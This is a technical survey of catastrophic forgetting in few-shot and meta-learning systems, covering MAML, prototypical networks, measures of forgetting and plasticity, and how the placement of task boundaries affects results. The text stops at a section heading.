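# Catastrophic forgetting in few-shot learners trained on a changing stream of tasks

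## Few-shot learning, meta-learning and forgetting

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from very few labelled examples, often one to five per category. Most systems that can do this rely on meta-learning, in which they first train on many small tasks so that they can learn similar tasks quickly. If the kind of task changes during this training, for example from handwritten characters to photographs, the model will often lose its ability to learn new characters quickly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. They have known of it in neural networks since the late 1980s, well before current few-shot methods existed.

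### A task made of five images

An N-way K-shot task has N categories and K labelled examples of each, and the usual choice is 5-way 1-shot. The experimenter picks five categories of image that the model has never trained on, say lions, violins, school buses, vases and crabs, and supplies one labelled picture of each. The model may learn from these five pictures, called the support set. It must then sort further pictures of the same five categories, called the query set, and its accuracy on them is its score for the task. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used 15 query pictures per category in its photograph experiments, or 75 per task. Guessing would get 20% of them right.

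Labels are local to each task. "Class 1" can mean lions in one task and vases in the next, so a model gains nothing by memorising which label goes with lions. It has to infer what each label means from each task's support set.

The standard benchmarks also use different categories for training and testing. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with only 20 drawings of each. The other common benchmark, miniImageNet, has 600 colour photographs in each of 100 categories. Snell and colleagues used 64 of these categories for training, 16 for monitoring progress and 20 for the final test.

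### Learning a starting point

A network trained only on the five support pictures fits those five and generalises badly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which avoids this by learning starting weights from which a step or two of ordinary training on a support set is enough to learn the task. These starting weights, written $\theta$, are the meta-parameters, which the learner carries from one task to the next.

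The algorithm has two nested loops. In the inner loop it takes a task $i$, with support set $S_i$ and query set $Q_i$, and adapts to it. Starting from $\theta$, it computes the loss $L$ (a number that grows with the model's errors) on the support set and moves the weights a short way downhill:

$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta, S_i)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move, and several such steps are possible. The outer loop then computes the loss of the adapted weights on the query set, adds up the losses over a batch of tasks, and looks for the $\theta$ that makes the total small:

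$$\min_\theta \sum_i L(\theta'_i, Q_i)$$

In practice this means another gradient step, now on $\theta$ itself, with its own step size $\beta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L(\theta'_i, Q_i)$$

The algorithm then discards the adapted weights $\theta'_i$. The objective depends only on performance after adaptation, so $\theta$ has to be a good starting point but need not perform well on any task as it stands.

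A small regression experiment by Finn and colleagues compares ordinary pretraining with MAML. Each task was to fit a sine wave, with its own amplitude and phase, from a few points. A network given ordinary pretraining on all the waves together had received contradictory targets for the same input, and it could not fit a new wave from a few points. The MAML network adapted from five points, and even when they all lay in one half of the input range, it recovered the shape of the wave in the other half.

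One technical wrinkle is that $\theta'_i$ itself depends on $\theta$, so the outer gradient passes through the inner one and picks up second derivatives:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta'_i, Q_i) = \left(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta L(\theta, S_i)\right) \nabla_{\theta'_i} L(\theta'_i, Q_i)$$

The second derivatives take a lot of computation and are mostly unnecessary. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, the full method reached 48.7% accuracy. A version without second derivatives reached 48.1%, a difference well inside the margin of error, and ran the network's computations about a third faster. Fine-tuning a conventional network reached 28.9% on the same benchmark. These results are from 2017 and used a network of four convolutional layers, so the differences between them are more interesting today than the absolute accuracies.

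All of this rests on an assumption. MAML draws its tasks from one fixed source, a task distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$, and the tasks it must later learn come from that source too. A toy model with a single weight shows what the assumption is doing. Suppose task $i$ has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - c_i)^2$, so that $c_i$ is the ideal weight for that task. One inner step gives $\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha(\theta - c_i)$, which leaves a query loss of

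$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2(\theta - c_i)^2$$

The total over many tasks is smallest when the starting point $\theta$ is the average of the $c_i$ for the tasks the outer loop has been drawing. If the source of tasks changes to one with different ideal weights, the outer loop moves $\theta$ to the new average, and no term in the objective keeps it near the old one.

Prototypical networks, the method of Snell and colleagues, do without the inner gradient step. A neural network $f_\phi$ turns each picture into a point in a space, the model takes the average $c_k$ of the support points of each class $k$ as that class's prototype, and it assigns a query picture $x$ to the classes with probabilities that fall with distance:

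$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_k))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_{k'}))}$$

In prototypical networks, the meta-parameters are the weights $\phi$ of the network that embeds the images, and learning a new class only requires averaging the embeddings of its examples. The method did slightly better than MAML on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks (49.4%) and clearly better with five examples per class (68.2% against 63.1%). The comparison is not quite equal, however, because Snell and colleagues trained on harder tasks, with 20 or 30 classes. MAML also applies to regression and reinforcement learning, where there may be no classes to average. Prototypical networks can forget because the prototypes depend on the embedding. If $\phi$ is later trained on a different kind of image, characters whose embeddings were far apart may end up close together.

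### Forgetting in an ordinary network

Meta-learning is built on ordinary neural-network training and has the same weakness, catastrophic forgetting. If a network is trained on task A until it performs well, and then on task B alone, in the simplest case the new weights solve B but no longer solve A.

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen made catastrophic forgetting famous in 1989 with an arithmetic experiment, which French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that add one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within one to five rounds, its accuracy on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right.

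People also forget old material when they learn new material, but less abruptly. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives, and found that memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network with a similar procedure, its recall of the first list collapsed. Roger Ratcliff reported similar collapses in 1990 across networks of several types and sizes, which suggested that the problem was not limited to one design.

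French attributes forgetting to the single set of shared weights in which a standard network stores everything. Each fact is spread over many weights, and each weight takes part in many facts. This lets the network generalise to new inputs, but it also means that a change made to learn one fact disturbs others. After the network learns task A, training on task B moves the weights to a setting that works for B, regardless of whether A still works there. If performance changed smoothly with the weights, a short move would do little harm, but French points to evidence of what he calls "weight cliffs", where even a small move ruins earlier learning.

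The difficulty comes from the order of training. The same network can usually learn both tasks A and B if training alternates between them in small steps. The problem arises when the old data are gone or going back over them is impractical, which is why storing some of them is among the oldest remedies.

An early dispute over how to measure forgetting bears directly on few-shot learners. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff tested whether a network could still produce the old answers. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring how long the network takes to relearn the old material, a test the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had devised for human memory. Some networks that appeared to have forgotten everything had kept a good deal, because a little retraining brought it back. Later work found that the old material is not always so easy to recover, and French notes that most discussions came to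 use both tests.

Catastrophic forgetting persists in modern networks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 overview, lists it as the most striking way in which deep networks fall short of human learning when they train on something new.

### Stability and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is one end of a general trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn something new, and stability, the ability to keep what the system has learned. A learning system needs both, but changes that help one tend to hurt the other. At the other end, a network with all its weights frozen keeps what it has learned but can't learn anything new.

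Networks can also become too stable without being designed that way. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) discuss what connectionist researchers call entrenchment, where the items a network learned first resist change and later items are never learned as well. Psychologists see a parallel in people, who process words from early childhood faster and more accurately than words they acquired later. Standard training scales each weight change by the slope of a unit's S-shaped response curve. That slope is nearly zero once the unit's output is close to 0 or 1, so the weights barely change even when the output is badly wrong. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope lets the weights keep changing. In simulations by Mermillod and colleagues, the advantage of early items vanished with the constant and returned without it. They also found that a network whose early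 patterns had become entrenched forgot much less when new patterns arrived. The same setting can therefore move a network towards either entrenchment or forgetting.

A few-shot learner faces the trade-off between plasticity and stability in both of its training loops. The inner loop has to be highly plastic, because it must change the model's behaviour a great deal after only five pictures. The outer loop has to be stable enough that the starting point for one kind of task survives training on another. Reducing forgetting by making every weight harder to change may well protect the starting point but impair the fast adaptation that made it useful.

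### Where the change happens

Papers on forgetting in few-shot learners use similar words for quite different experiments. Son, Lee and Kim (2023), in *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, rightly complain of a lack of unified terminology. They use "OML" for online meta-learning, in which tasks arrive one by one from an unchanging source, but it is also the name of a well-known method for a different problem, discussed below. The experiments differ in which meta-learning loop the change affects.

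The task distribution itself can change during meta-training. In *Addressing Catastrophic Forgetting in Few-Shot Problems*, Yap, Ritter and Barber (2021) give the example of a model meta-trained on Omniglot, then CIFAR-FS (a set of small colour photographs), then miniImageNet. Each dataset is a task distribution with its own training and test categories. They showed that a model trained with MAML loses its few-shot ability on the earlier datasets as later ones arrive. For example, it gets worse at learning Omniglot characters from a few drawings, including characters it never saw in training, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network lost particular answers. The usual workaround is to meta-learn a separate model for each dataset, which works but gives up on having a single learner for all of them.

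Continual meta-learning is an attempt to solve this problem. It updates the meta-parameters on a stream of tasks whose distribution changes, and aims to keep old kinds of task quick to relearn. Son and colleagues describe it as "continually learning to learn". In their scheme, each inner loop still has a fixed set of examples, and the outer loop receives the tasks as a stream.

*Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning* (He, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2019) explains why the goal is to relearn old tasks quickly rather than to remember them. Methods against forgetting in ordinary networks generally assume that a single setting of the weights fits all the data so far. That assumption fails when the right answer depends on the task as well as the input. If labels are local to each task, a picture of a lion may be class 1 today and class 3 tomorrow, and no fixed network can give both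 answers to the same picture. Some loss of performance at each switch is then unavoidable, and the reasonable goal is to recover the old skill from a few examples. He and colleagues call this "faster remembering", which resembles Ebbinghaus's relearning test. They also point out that the meta-parameters are themselves weights trained on one task after another and will forget like any others, so protections devised for ordinary networks, such as elastic weight consolidation (which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks), should be applied to the meta-parameters.

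A different problem arises when a learner that has finished meta-training then has to learn from a sequence. In *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, Javed and White (2019) took a few hundred Omniglot characters and showed the learner all five drawings of one character, then all five of the next, and so on, in a single pass. At the end, the learner had to recognise all the characters. Here the stream runs through the inner loop, and learning the two-hundredth character can overwrite the first. To reduce this forgetting, Javed and White meta-learned the representation, which is the set of features computed by the learner's lower layers. During meta-training the learner went through many such sequences, and the outer loop adjusted the lower layers so that later updates to the upper layers would do little damage. They called the objective online-aware meta-learning, also abbreviated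 OML.

Meta-continual learning uses meta-learning in advance to produce a learner that forgets little when it later learns a sequence of tasks. Son and colleagues describe it as "learning to continually learn". The outer loop can sample practice sequences in any order and as often as needed, so the meta-parameters are not at risk of being forgotten while they are learned. However, the approach depends on the practice sequences resembling the later ones. *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, a paper of October 2026, uses an extreme version in which the model's weights are frozen after meta-training, so it has to learn new classes from examples in its input. In that paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the practice classes and the later classes do not overlap. In its chest X-ray experiments, the classes are the same and only the images differ, because data were limited. This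 is a weaker test of whether the learner can handle something new.

Neither meta-continual learning nor continual meta-learning describes a learner already at work in an environment that changes without notice. For example, a robot trained in a factory may go to work in people's homes, where some tasks are familiar, some are new, and old ones return unannounced. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation* (Caccia et al., 2020) introduces a benchmark called OSAKA for this case. The learner is trained in advance, as in meta-continual learning, but it may also need to keep updating its starting point, as in continual meta-learning. To adapt sensibly, it must first detect that the task has changed. Caccia and colleagues argue that advance training is not enough, because a learner whose lower layers stay fixed cannot build the new features that an unfamiliar kind of task may require. A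 learner that keeps changing those layers faces catastrophic forgetting again.

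## What is lost when the tasks change, and how the loss is measured

When the task distribution changes, a few-shot learner loses a good starting point. How much this hurts its performance depends mainly on how many examples it gets when an old kind of task comes back. A short calculation shows this for the one-weight model from the previous section, with noise added to the examples.

### A starting point that moves

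As before, each task has an ideal weight $c$, and a weight $w$ has loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-c)^2$ on it. The ideal weights of one task distribution lie scattered around a centre $m$ with variance 1. The learner starts at $\theta$ and sees $K$ examples, whose average gives a noisy estimate $\hat{c}$ of the ideal weight. If a single example has noise variance 4, the average of $K$ examples has variance $v = 4/K$. Adaptation moves the weight part of the way from $\theta$ to the estimate:

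$$\theta' = \rho\,\theta + (1-\rho)\,\hat{c}$$

The number $\rho$ is the share of the starting error that adaptation leaves in place. For one inner step of size $\alpha$ it equals $1-\alpha$, and further steps shrink it. Averaging over tasks and examples gives the expected loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho^2\left((\theta-m)^2+1\right) + (1-\rho)^2 v\right]$$

The first term is error left over from the starting point, and the second is noise from the examples. The larger $\rho$ is, the more the learner relies on its starting point rather than its examples. If $D = (\theta-m)^2+1$ is the typical squared distance from the starting point to a task's ideal weight, the best setting is $\rho = v/(D+v)$.

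Suppose the learner meta-trains on distribution A, with centre $m=0$, until the outer loop settles at $\theta = 0$. With one example per task, the best $\rho$ is 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.40. The stream then switches to distribution B, with centre $m=4$. The outer loop moves $\theta$ from 0 to 4, and the loss on B falls to 0.40. Meanwhile, the loss on A rises from 0.40 to 5.52, because $D$ grows from 1 to 17. A learner with no meta-training that simply copied its one example ($\rho = 0$) would do better on A, with a loss of 2.00. An evaluation on only the current tasks would miss this and show a full recovery from the switch.

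The learner can limit the damage by relying less on its starting point. Re-tuning $\rho$ to 0.19 brings the loss on A down to 1.62. With 25 examples per task, a learner that uses the best $\rho$ each time hardly notices the switch:

| Examples per task | Loss on A before B | After B, same $\rho$ | After B, best $\rho$ | Examples alone ($\rho=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 5.52 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
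| 25 | 0.069 | 0.221 | 0.079 | 0.080 |

With the best $\rho$, the loss never exceeds $v/2$, the loss from using the examples alone. So forgetting can raise the loss by at most $\frac{1}{2}v^2/(1+v)$, which is 1.6 for one example and 0.011 for 25. For larger $K$, this limit falls roughly as $1/K^2$, so a lost starting point matters most when examples are scarce. But the increase for the 25-example learner stays this small only if $\rho$ is changed. With its old $\rho$, its loss on A more than triples.

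The starting point also moves faster when each task has few examples. The outer loop's gradient is $\rho^2(\theta-m)$, so with an outer step size of 0.1 and $\rho=0.8$, $\theta$ covers half the distance to B in about 11 steps. The 25-example learner has a best $\rho$ of 0.14 and needs about 360 steps, because adaptation removes most of its error, leaving only a small gradient to move $\theta$.

Forgetting accounts for only part of the rise in loss from 0.40 to 1.62. If training alternated between A and B, $\theta$ would settle halfway, at 2, and the best one-example loss would be 1.11 on each distribution. Preventing forgetting while keeping a single starting point would thus undo less than half of the rise. The model probably exaggerates the conflict between A and B, since a real network has millions of weights and two distributions may need different values for only some of them.

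### Scores for forgetting and plasticity

Researchers usually record results in a table, where $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training stage $i$. With $S$ tasks in the sequence, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, give the average forgetting of task $t$ as

$$F_t = \frac{1}{S-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{S}\left(a_{t,t} - a_{i,t}\right)$$

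If a model's accuracy on the first of three tasks is 90% right after training on it, 60% after the second task and 30% after the third, the average drop from 90% is 45 points, and some papers report this as forgetting. Others count only the drop from 90% to the final 30%, which gives 60 points. Others measure the drop from the best score the model ever had on the task. Forgetting figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define forgetting the same way.

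The usual score for plasticity is current-task accuracy, the average accuracy on each task straight after training on it:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} a_{i,i}$$

Both scores test the model without adapting it first, which does not suit a few-shot learner because its class labels have no meaning until it has seen a support set. The natural replacement is accuracy after $k$ examples, $a^{(k)}_{i,j}$. The experimenter copies the model saved after stage $i$, adapts the copy on $k$ examples of task $j$, tests it on other examples of that task and discards it. Setting $k=0$ gives the ordinary accuracy. For a meta-learner, $j$ stands for a whole task distribution, and the score is an average over many tasks made from classes the learner has never trained on. Using $a^{(k)}$ in the formula for $F_t$ measures the loss of few-shot ability.

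Accuracy after $k$ examples descends from the relearning test that early connectionists took from Ebbinghaus, which counts the training steps needed to relearn. Xiong, Ren and Urtasun (2019), in *Learning to Remember from a Multi-Task Teacher*, point out that this count depends heavily on the training settings and the architecture, and that the network may never fully recover. The result also depends on what the relearning is compared with. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that studies have used the learner's own first attempt, its learning of alternative associations, and a learner that never met the material. A network may relearn something faster than it first learned it merely because it has become better at learning in general, and only the last comparison can rule that out.

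### Lost features or a stale output layer

A classifier's last layer turns features into class scores. If later training changes the features, the old last layer no longer fits them and accuracy collapses, even if the features still distinguish the old classes well. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) gives an extreme case in which the order of the features is shuffled. This ruins the old predictions but destroys no information, so a new last layer would restore the accuracy.

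The linear readout test, or linear probe, separates these two kinds of damage. In the version of Xiong and colleagues, it has four steps:

1. Train a network on task A.
2. Continue training all its layers on task B, without any data from A.
3. Freeze the network, run A's training examples through it and record the features just before the last layer.
4. Train a new linear layer on those features and test it on A's test examples.

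The drop in the new layer's accuracy on the same test from before to after training on B measures the loss of features. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call this deep forgetting and call the drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting. In their experiments, storing a small number of old examples was enough to preserve the features, but the gap between the two kinds of forgetting closed only when nearly all the old data stayed in training. In pretrained networks, the features hardly deteriorated.

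Davari and colleagues studied plain fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn, and found a wide gap between a network's own accuracy on an old task and that of a new linear layer trained on its features. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% right after training on it to 20.8% after all ten tasks, but a new linear layer reached 64.8%. With a network four times as wide, the new layer reached 70.5%, while the network's own accuracy barely changed, at 21.2%.

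The damage also concentrates in the upper layers. When Davari and colleagues trained a network on two halves of CIFAR-10, one after the other, readouts from the first two blocks of layers improved by about a point on the first half, while the readout from the last block lost 5.7 points. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) probed a first task after the network had trained on 49 others, and found that the loss grew with the size of a layer's representation space, which grew with depth.

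Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, dispute the reassuring reading of such results. A readout can do fairly well on a task before the network has trained on it, because features from other tasks help. They therefore divide the loss by the earlier gain:

$$\frac{r_{t,t} - r_{t+n,t}}{r_{t,t} - r_{t-1,t}}$$

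Here $r_{i,t}$ is either kind of accuracy on task $t$ after stage $i$. Suppose readout accuracy is 50% before a task, 60% after it and 51% some tasks later. The network has then lost nine of the ten points it gained from the task, or 90%. By this measure, in a sequence of five-class tasks from miniImageNet, features were forgotten about as badly as outputs, except on the first few tasks.

To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end, the first network was barely better at the omitted task than the second. The knowledge it had retained was also available from the other tasks. They also compared the continually trained network with an ensemble of copies saved after each task. The ensemble learned in the same way but could not forget, and its features worked substantially better on a task outside the sequence.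 Few-shot learners depend on good general features, so forgetting would hurt them even if they never saw an old task again.

The distinction matters more for some few-shot learners than for others. Prototypical networks have no old output layer to become outdated, so any forgetting must lie in the features. MAML's last layer is part of the starting point and adapts along with the other layers. The readout test is generous by few-shot standards because it normally uses all of the old task's training data. Davari and colleagues came closer to few-shot conditions by rebuilding class averages from five stored examples per class at the end of the ten tasks. For a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls pictures of the same class together, accuracy on the first task was then 48.0%.

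Old facts can sometimes be recovered without new labels or a new layer. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes settings in which fine-tuning on new facts first hides the old ones and then restores them. A shared shift in the network hides the old facts while it learns the new ones, and normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network, later removes that shift. Testing the network halfway through such training would show a loss that later goes away by itself.

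### Recovery after five examples

Inamdar and colleagues made accuracy after $k$ examples their main measure, and it changed the picture of which methods forget. They built five sequences of image tasks:

| Sequence | Tasks | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| SEQ-MNIST-5 | 5 tasks, 2 classes each | Pairs of handwritten digits |
| SEQ-CIFAR100-10 | 10 tasks, 10 classes each | Random groups of CIFAR-100 classes |
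| SEQ-CIFAR100-20 | 20 tasks, 5 classes each | Random groups of CIFAR-100 classes |
| STRUCT-CIFAR100-20 | 20 tasks, 5 classes each | The dataset's own families of related classes |
| ROT-MNIST-20 | 20 tasks, 10 classes each | All ten digits, turned a further 20° each time |

Assigning classes to tasks at random tends to put related classes in different tasks, so the tasks overlap. Grouping the classes by family, with all the flowers in one task, leaves less in common between tasks.

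Inamdar and colleagues trained six methods on each sequence, including elastic weight consolidation and plain fine-tuning, which had no protection against forgetting. Experience replay mixed 500 stored examples into later training, and a variant called DER++ also trained the network to reproduce its old outputs on them. A-GEM altered updates that would have raised the loss on stored examples, and MER combined replay with meta-learning. They saved the model after each task, then tested every saved model on every task in the sequence, past and future, with $k$ = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Adaptation took ten gradient steps. A sequence of 20 tasks required 2,000 tests per method.

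With no examples, plain fine-tuning often scored close to chance on old tasks and replay did far better, as usual. After five examples, fine-tuning regained most of its lost performance and came close to the methods that had replayed old data throughout training. The gain was much larger on old tasks than on tasks the model had not yet trained on, which Inamdar and colleagues take as evidence that the model was recovering old knowledge and not just learning quickly. They suggest that a practitioner might sometimes skip replay and briefly adapt the model to the current task.

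Plasticity changed too. Current-task accuracy was about the same for every method, because all of them could learn the current task with enough training, but accuracy on future tasks after ten examples differed clearly. Elastic weight consolidation did well on the short digit sequence but poorly on the 20-task sequences, where it kept getting worse after the first few tasks. This happened even on the rotated digits, where every task is the same problem at a new angle. Plain fine-tuning and replay improved slightly over the same sequences. Inamdar and colleagues used settings from the methods' original papers, so elastic weight consolidation might have declined less with a weaker penalty. Still, a few-shot learner can pass the usual plasticity test while becoming steadily worse at learning from a few examples.

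To measure the speed of adaptation separately from the final accuracy, they devised a score called SAUCE (Scaled Area Under the Adaptation CurvE). Let $l_k$ be the model's error after $k$ examples. The first step is to rescale the errors so that the model's worst is 1 and its best is 0:

$$\tilde{l}_k = \frac{l_k - \min l}{\max l - \min l}$$

SAUCE is the area under the curve of $\tilde{l}_k$ from zero to $K$ examples, divided by $K$, so a lower score means faster adaptation. A model whose error falls in a straight line scores 0.5. One that makes most of its progress on the first example might score 0.1.

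SAUCE doesn't measure how good a model becomes, because it is scaled to the model's own best and worst accuracy. A model that goes from 20% to 22% accuracy on its first example can score better than one that climbs gradually from 20% to 80%. Inamdar and colleagues report that replay methods, which reach high accuracy, have worse SAUCE scores than plain fine-tuning and are less suited to very small numbers of examples. Relying on that advice is risky without also checking the accuracies.

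The same problem shows up in their proposed remedy. Foresight meta-learning prepares the model for tasks it is about to meet. Before training on task $t+1$, the method takes five examples per class from each of the next few tasks, usually three, and makes a MAML update:

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t - \beta\nabla_\theta \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+L} L_i\left(U_k(\theta_t)\right)$$

Here $U_k(\theta_t)$ is the model after adapting to task $i$ on a few examples, $L_i$ is its loss on further examples of that task, and $L$ is the number of tasks ahead. Ordinary training on task $t+1$ then starts from $\theta'_t$. The model has to stay $L$ tasks behind the stream so that examples from the tasks ahead are available in time.

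For most methods, the update improved five-example accuracy on tasks beyond the ones it had sampled, and sometimes on old tasks as well. It gave elastic weight consolidation little benefit. On STRUCT-CIFAR100-20, the update made accuracy on future tasks worse. The tasks in that sequence have little in common, and practice on the next three can help with the seventh only if they share something. The update still improved SAUCE on that sequence, in some cases steadily as training went on. The model reached its final accuracy in fewer examples, but that accuracy was lower, so the faster adaptation was of little use.

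### What the recovery shows

The recovery of plain fine-tuning is good evidence that a network can score low on an old task without having lost what it learned. But the networks of Inamdar and colleagues had learned their tasks very differently from a few-shot learner. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so they trained on 2,500 pictures for each five-class task, and they passed over them 50 times. The five examples used for recovery came from the same training set, so the networks had already trained on those exact pictures. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learner that only ever saw five pictures of a class would keep anything of it.

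The amount of training also affects forgetting. In an experiment in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a small network made one pass through each of six tasks without replay. Forgetting rose sharply with the amount of data per task and then levelled off. More data also meant more updates on the current task, which pushed the network further from the old tasks. A learner that trains briefly on each task may therefore disturb its old tasks less, though it has also learned less that it could forget.

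A few-shot learner mainly risks losing the ability to learn new classes from an earlier dataset, as in the experiments of Yap and colleagues, and relearning old classes does not test that. All the sequences here stay within one dataset, so the centre $m$ in the one-weight model may hardly move, and the learner should recover quickly. Accuracy on future tasks is closer to what matters for a few-shot learner, but it tests whether new classes get easier to learn within a single kind of image, not whether the learner can still learn them after a change to another kind.

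The control is also weaker than that of Hess and colleagues. Comparing old tasks with future ones controls for the network's general ability to learn. However, when each task has its own classes, only the old tasks have output weights that were previously fitted to them, which may explain part of their head start. Leaving one task out of an otherwise identical sequence would test more directly what the network retains from that task.

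### Forgetting that weakens with practice

Most experiments on forgetting use a short sequence of tasks and never return to the old ones. Davidson and Mozer (2020), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, did return to them and found that an ordinary network became more resistant to forgetting as it learned more.

Each of their ten tasks was a yes-or-no question about computer-generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. They introduced the tasks one at a time. In each round, half of the training examples came from the newest task and half from all the earlier ones, and training continued until the network reached 95% accuracy on every task. They ran the whole sequence 180 times, varying the order of the tasks and the visual property the questions were about.

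The second task took longer to learn than the first, and learning it severely disrupted performance on the first. From the third task on, new tasks took less and less training to learn, and old tasks took less retraining each time. By the last few rounds, the forgetting of the first task had essentially disappeared. An experiment with only two tasks, the usual design in research on forgetting, would have tested the network only when it performed worst.

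Since the network was practising the old tasks while it learned each new one, Davidson and Mozer needed another experiment to see forgetting directly. They copied the network at the start of each round, trained the copy on the new task alone and tracked accuracy on the old tasks. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, so they wrote accuracy as $0.5 + 0.5m$, where memory strength $m$ runs from 0 to 1 and decays as

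$$m = \alpha e^{-\beta t}$$

with $t$ counting batches of training on the new task. The decay rate $\beta$ fell with each round of practice on the old task. It also fell with the number of tasks the network already knew. From the third task on, a later task that had been trained just once decayed more slowly than an earlier one at the same stage.

The similarity of tasks mattered mostly at the start. When the first two tasks involved different properties, such as colour and shape, the interference between them nearly vanished, but results in later rounds hardly changed. MAML did not help in this setting. A version that split each batch between adaptation and meta-training needed more examples overall than plain training.

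This result is encouraging, but it was obtained with continued access to the old data, which amounts to generous replay. Inamdar and colleagues did not have their networks keep practicing old tasks in this way, and found that old-task accuracy after ten examples stayed roughly level over 20 tasks instead of improving. Practice is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two studies differ in many other ways. Davidson and Mozer's tasks were also closely related questions about pictures from one generator, and their networks needed thousands of examples to reach 95% accuracy. It remains open whether a few-shot learner would become more robust in the same way if it meta-trained on a series of very different datasets.

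### Where the boundaries fall

To compute any of these scores, someone must decide where one task ends and the next begins. This is easy with separate datasets, but a stream that changes gradually has no natural boundaries. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested how much the choice matters. They took 40 weeks of traffic records from a Czech internet provider and trained a model to forecast the next ten minutes for 100 network addresses. They kept the data, model and training budget the same, but cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days. The scores below are errors multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. Forgetting is the final error on a past task minus the lowest earlier error on it, so a negative number indicates improvement.

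| Method | Error, 9 days | 30 days | 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

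Learning without Forgetting trains the model to keep giving its earlier answers while it learns from new data. Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Plain fine-tuning causes almost no forgetting with 9-day or 30-day tasks but a lot with 44-day tasks. Someone who tested only the shorter tasks could reasonably conclude that this stream has no forgetting problem.

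The errors are hard to compare across columns because Filat and colleagues rescale the target by its largest value within each task, which makes the unit of error depend on how the stream is cut into tasks. The ranking of methods within each column doesn't have this problem, and it still changes from column to column. The study covers only one stream and three window lengths, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

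Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, produced a similar effect in a fully controlled setting. The weights of a small teacher network drifted along a fixed path while a student network learned to copy its outputs. The student always received 10,000 training examples in total, divided among 5, 10 or 50 tasks along the path. With more tasks, the student ended up worse on stretches of the path where the teacher differed most from its final state, and better on stretches where the teacher resembled that state, even early ones. Reversing the task order reversed the pattern of errors along the path. Shuffling the tasks removed the link between a stretch's original position on the path and how well the student retained it.

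The placement of task boundaries can affect the forgetting score in two ways. If the training method ignores boundaries, the final model is the same wherever they fall, but the score still changes because the experimenter averages over different segments. Other methods use the boundaries during training. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, works out at each boundary which weights to protect, so moving a boundary changes the model as well as the score. Replay may also change if the boundaries determine which examples are stored.

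Standard benchmarks don't fix how classes are grouped into tasks. Korte and colleagues found that researchers run the split version of CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task, and often draw the groups at random for each run. The grouping can matter a lot. In experiments by Inamdar and colleagues, A-GEM learned new tasks well from ten examples when the CIFAR-100 tasks followed the families of classes, but poorly when the same classes were divided into ten random groups. In a few-shot benchmark, the experimenter also chooses when the source of tasks changes. Cumulative accuracy, the learner's average accuracy over the whole stream, can be computed without task boundaries, but it doesn't separate forgetting from slow learning.

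## Weight consolidation for the starting point of a few-shot learner

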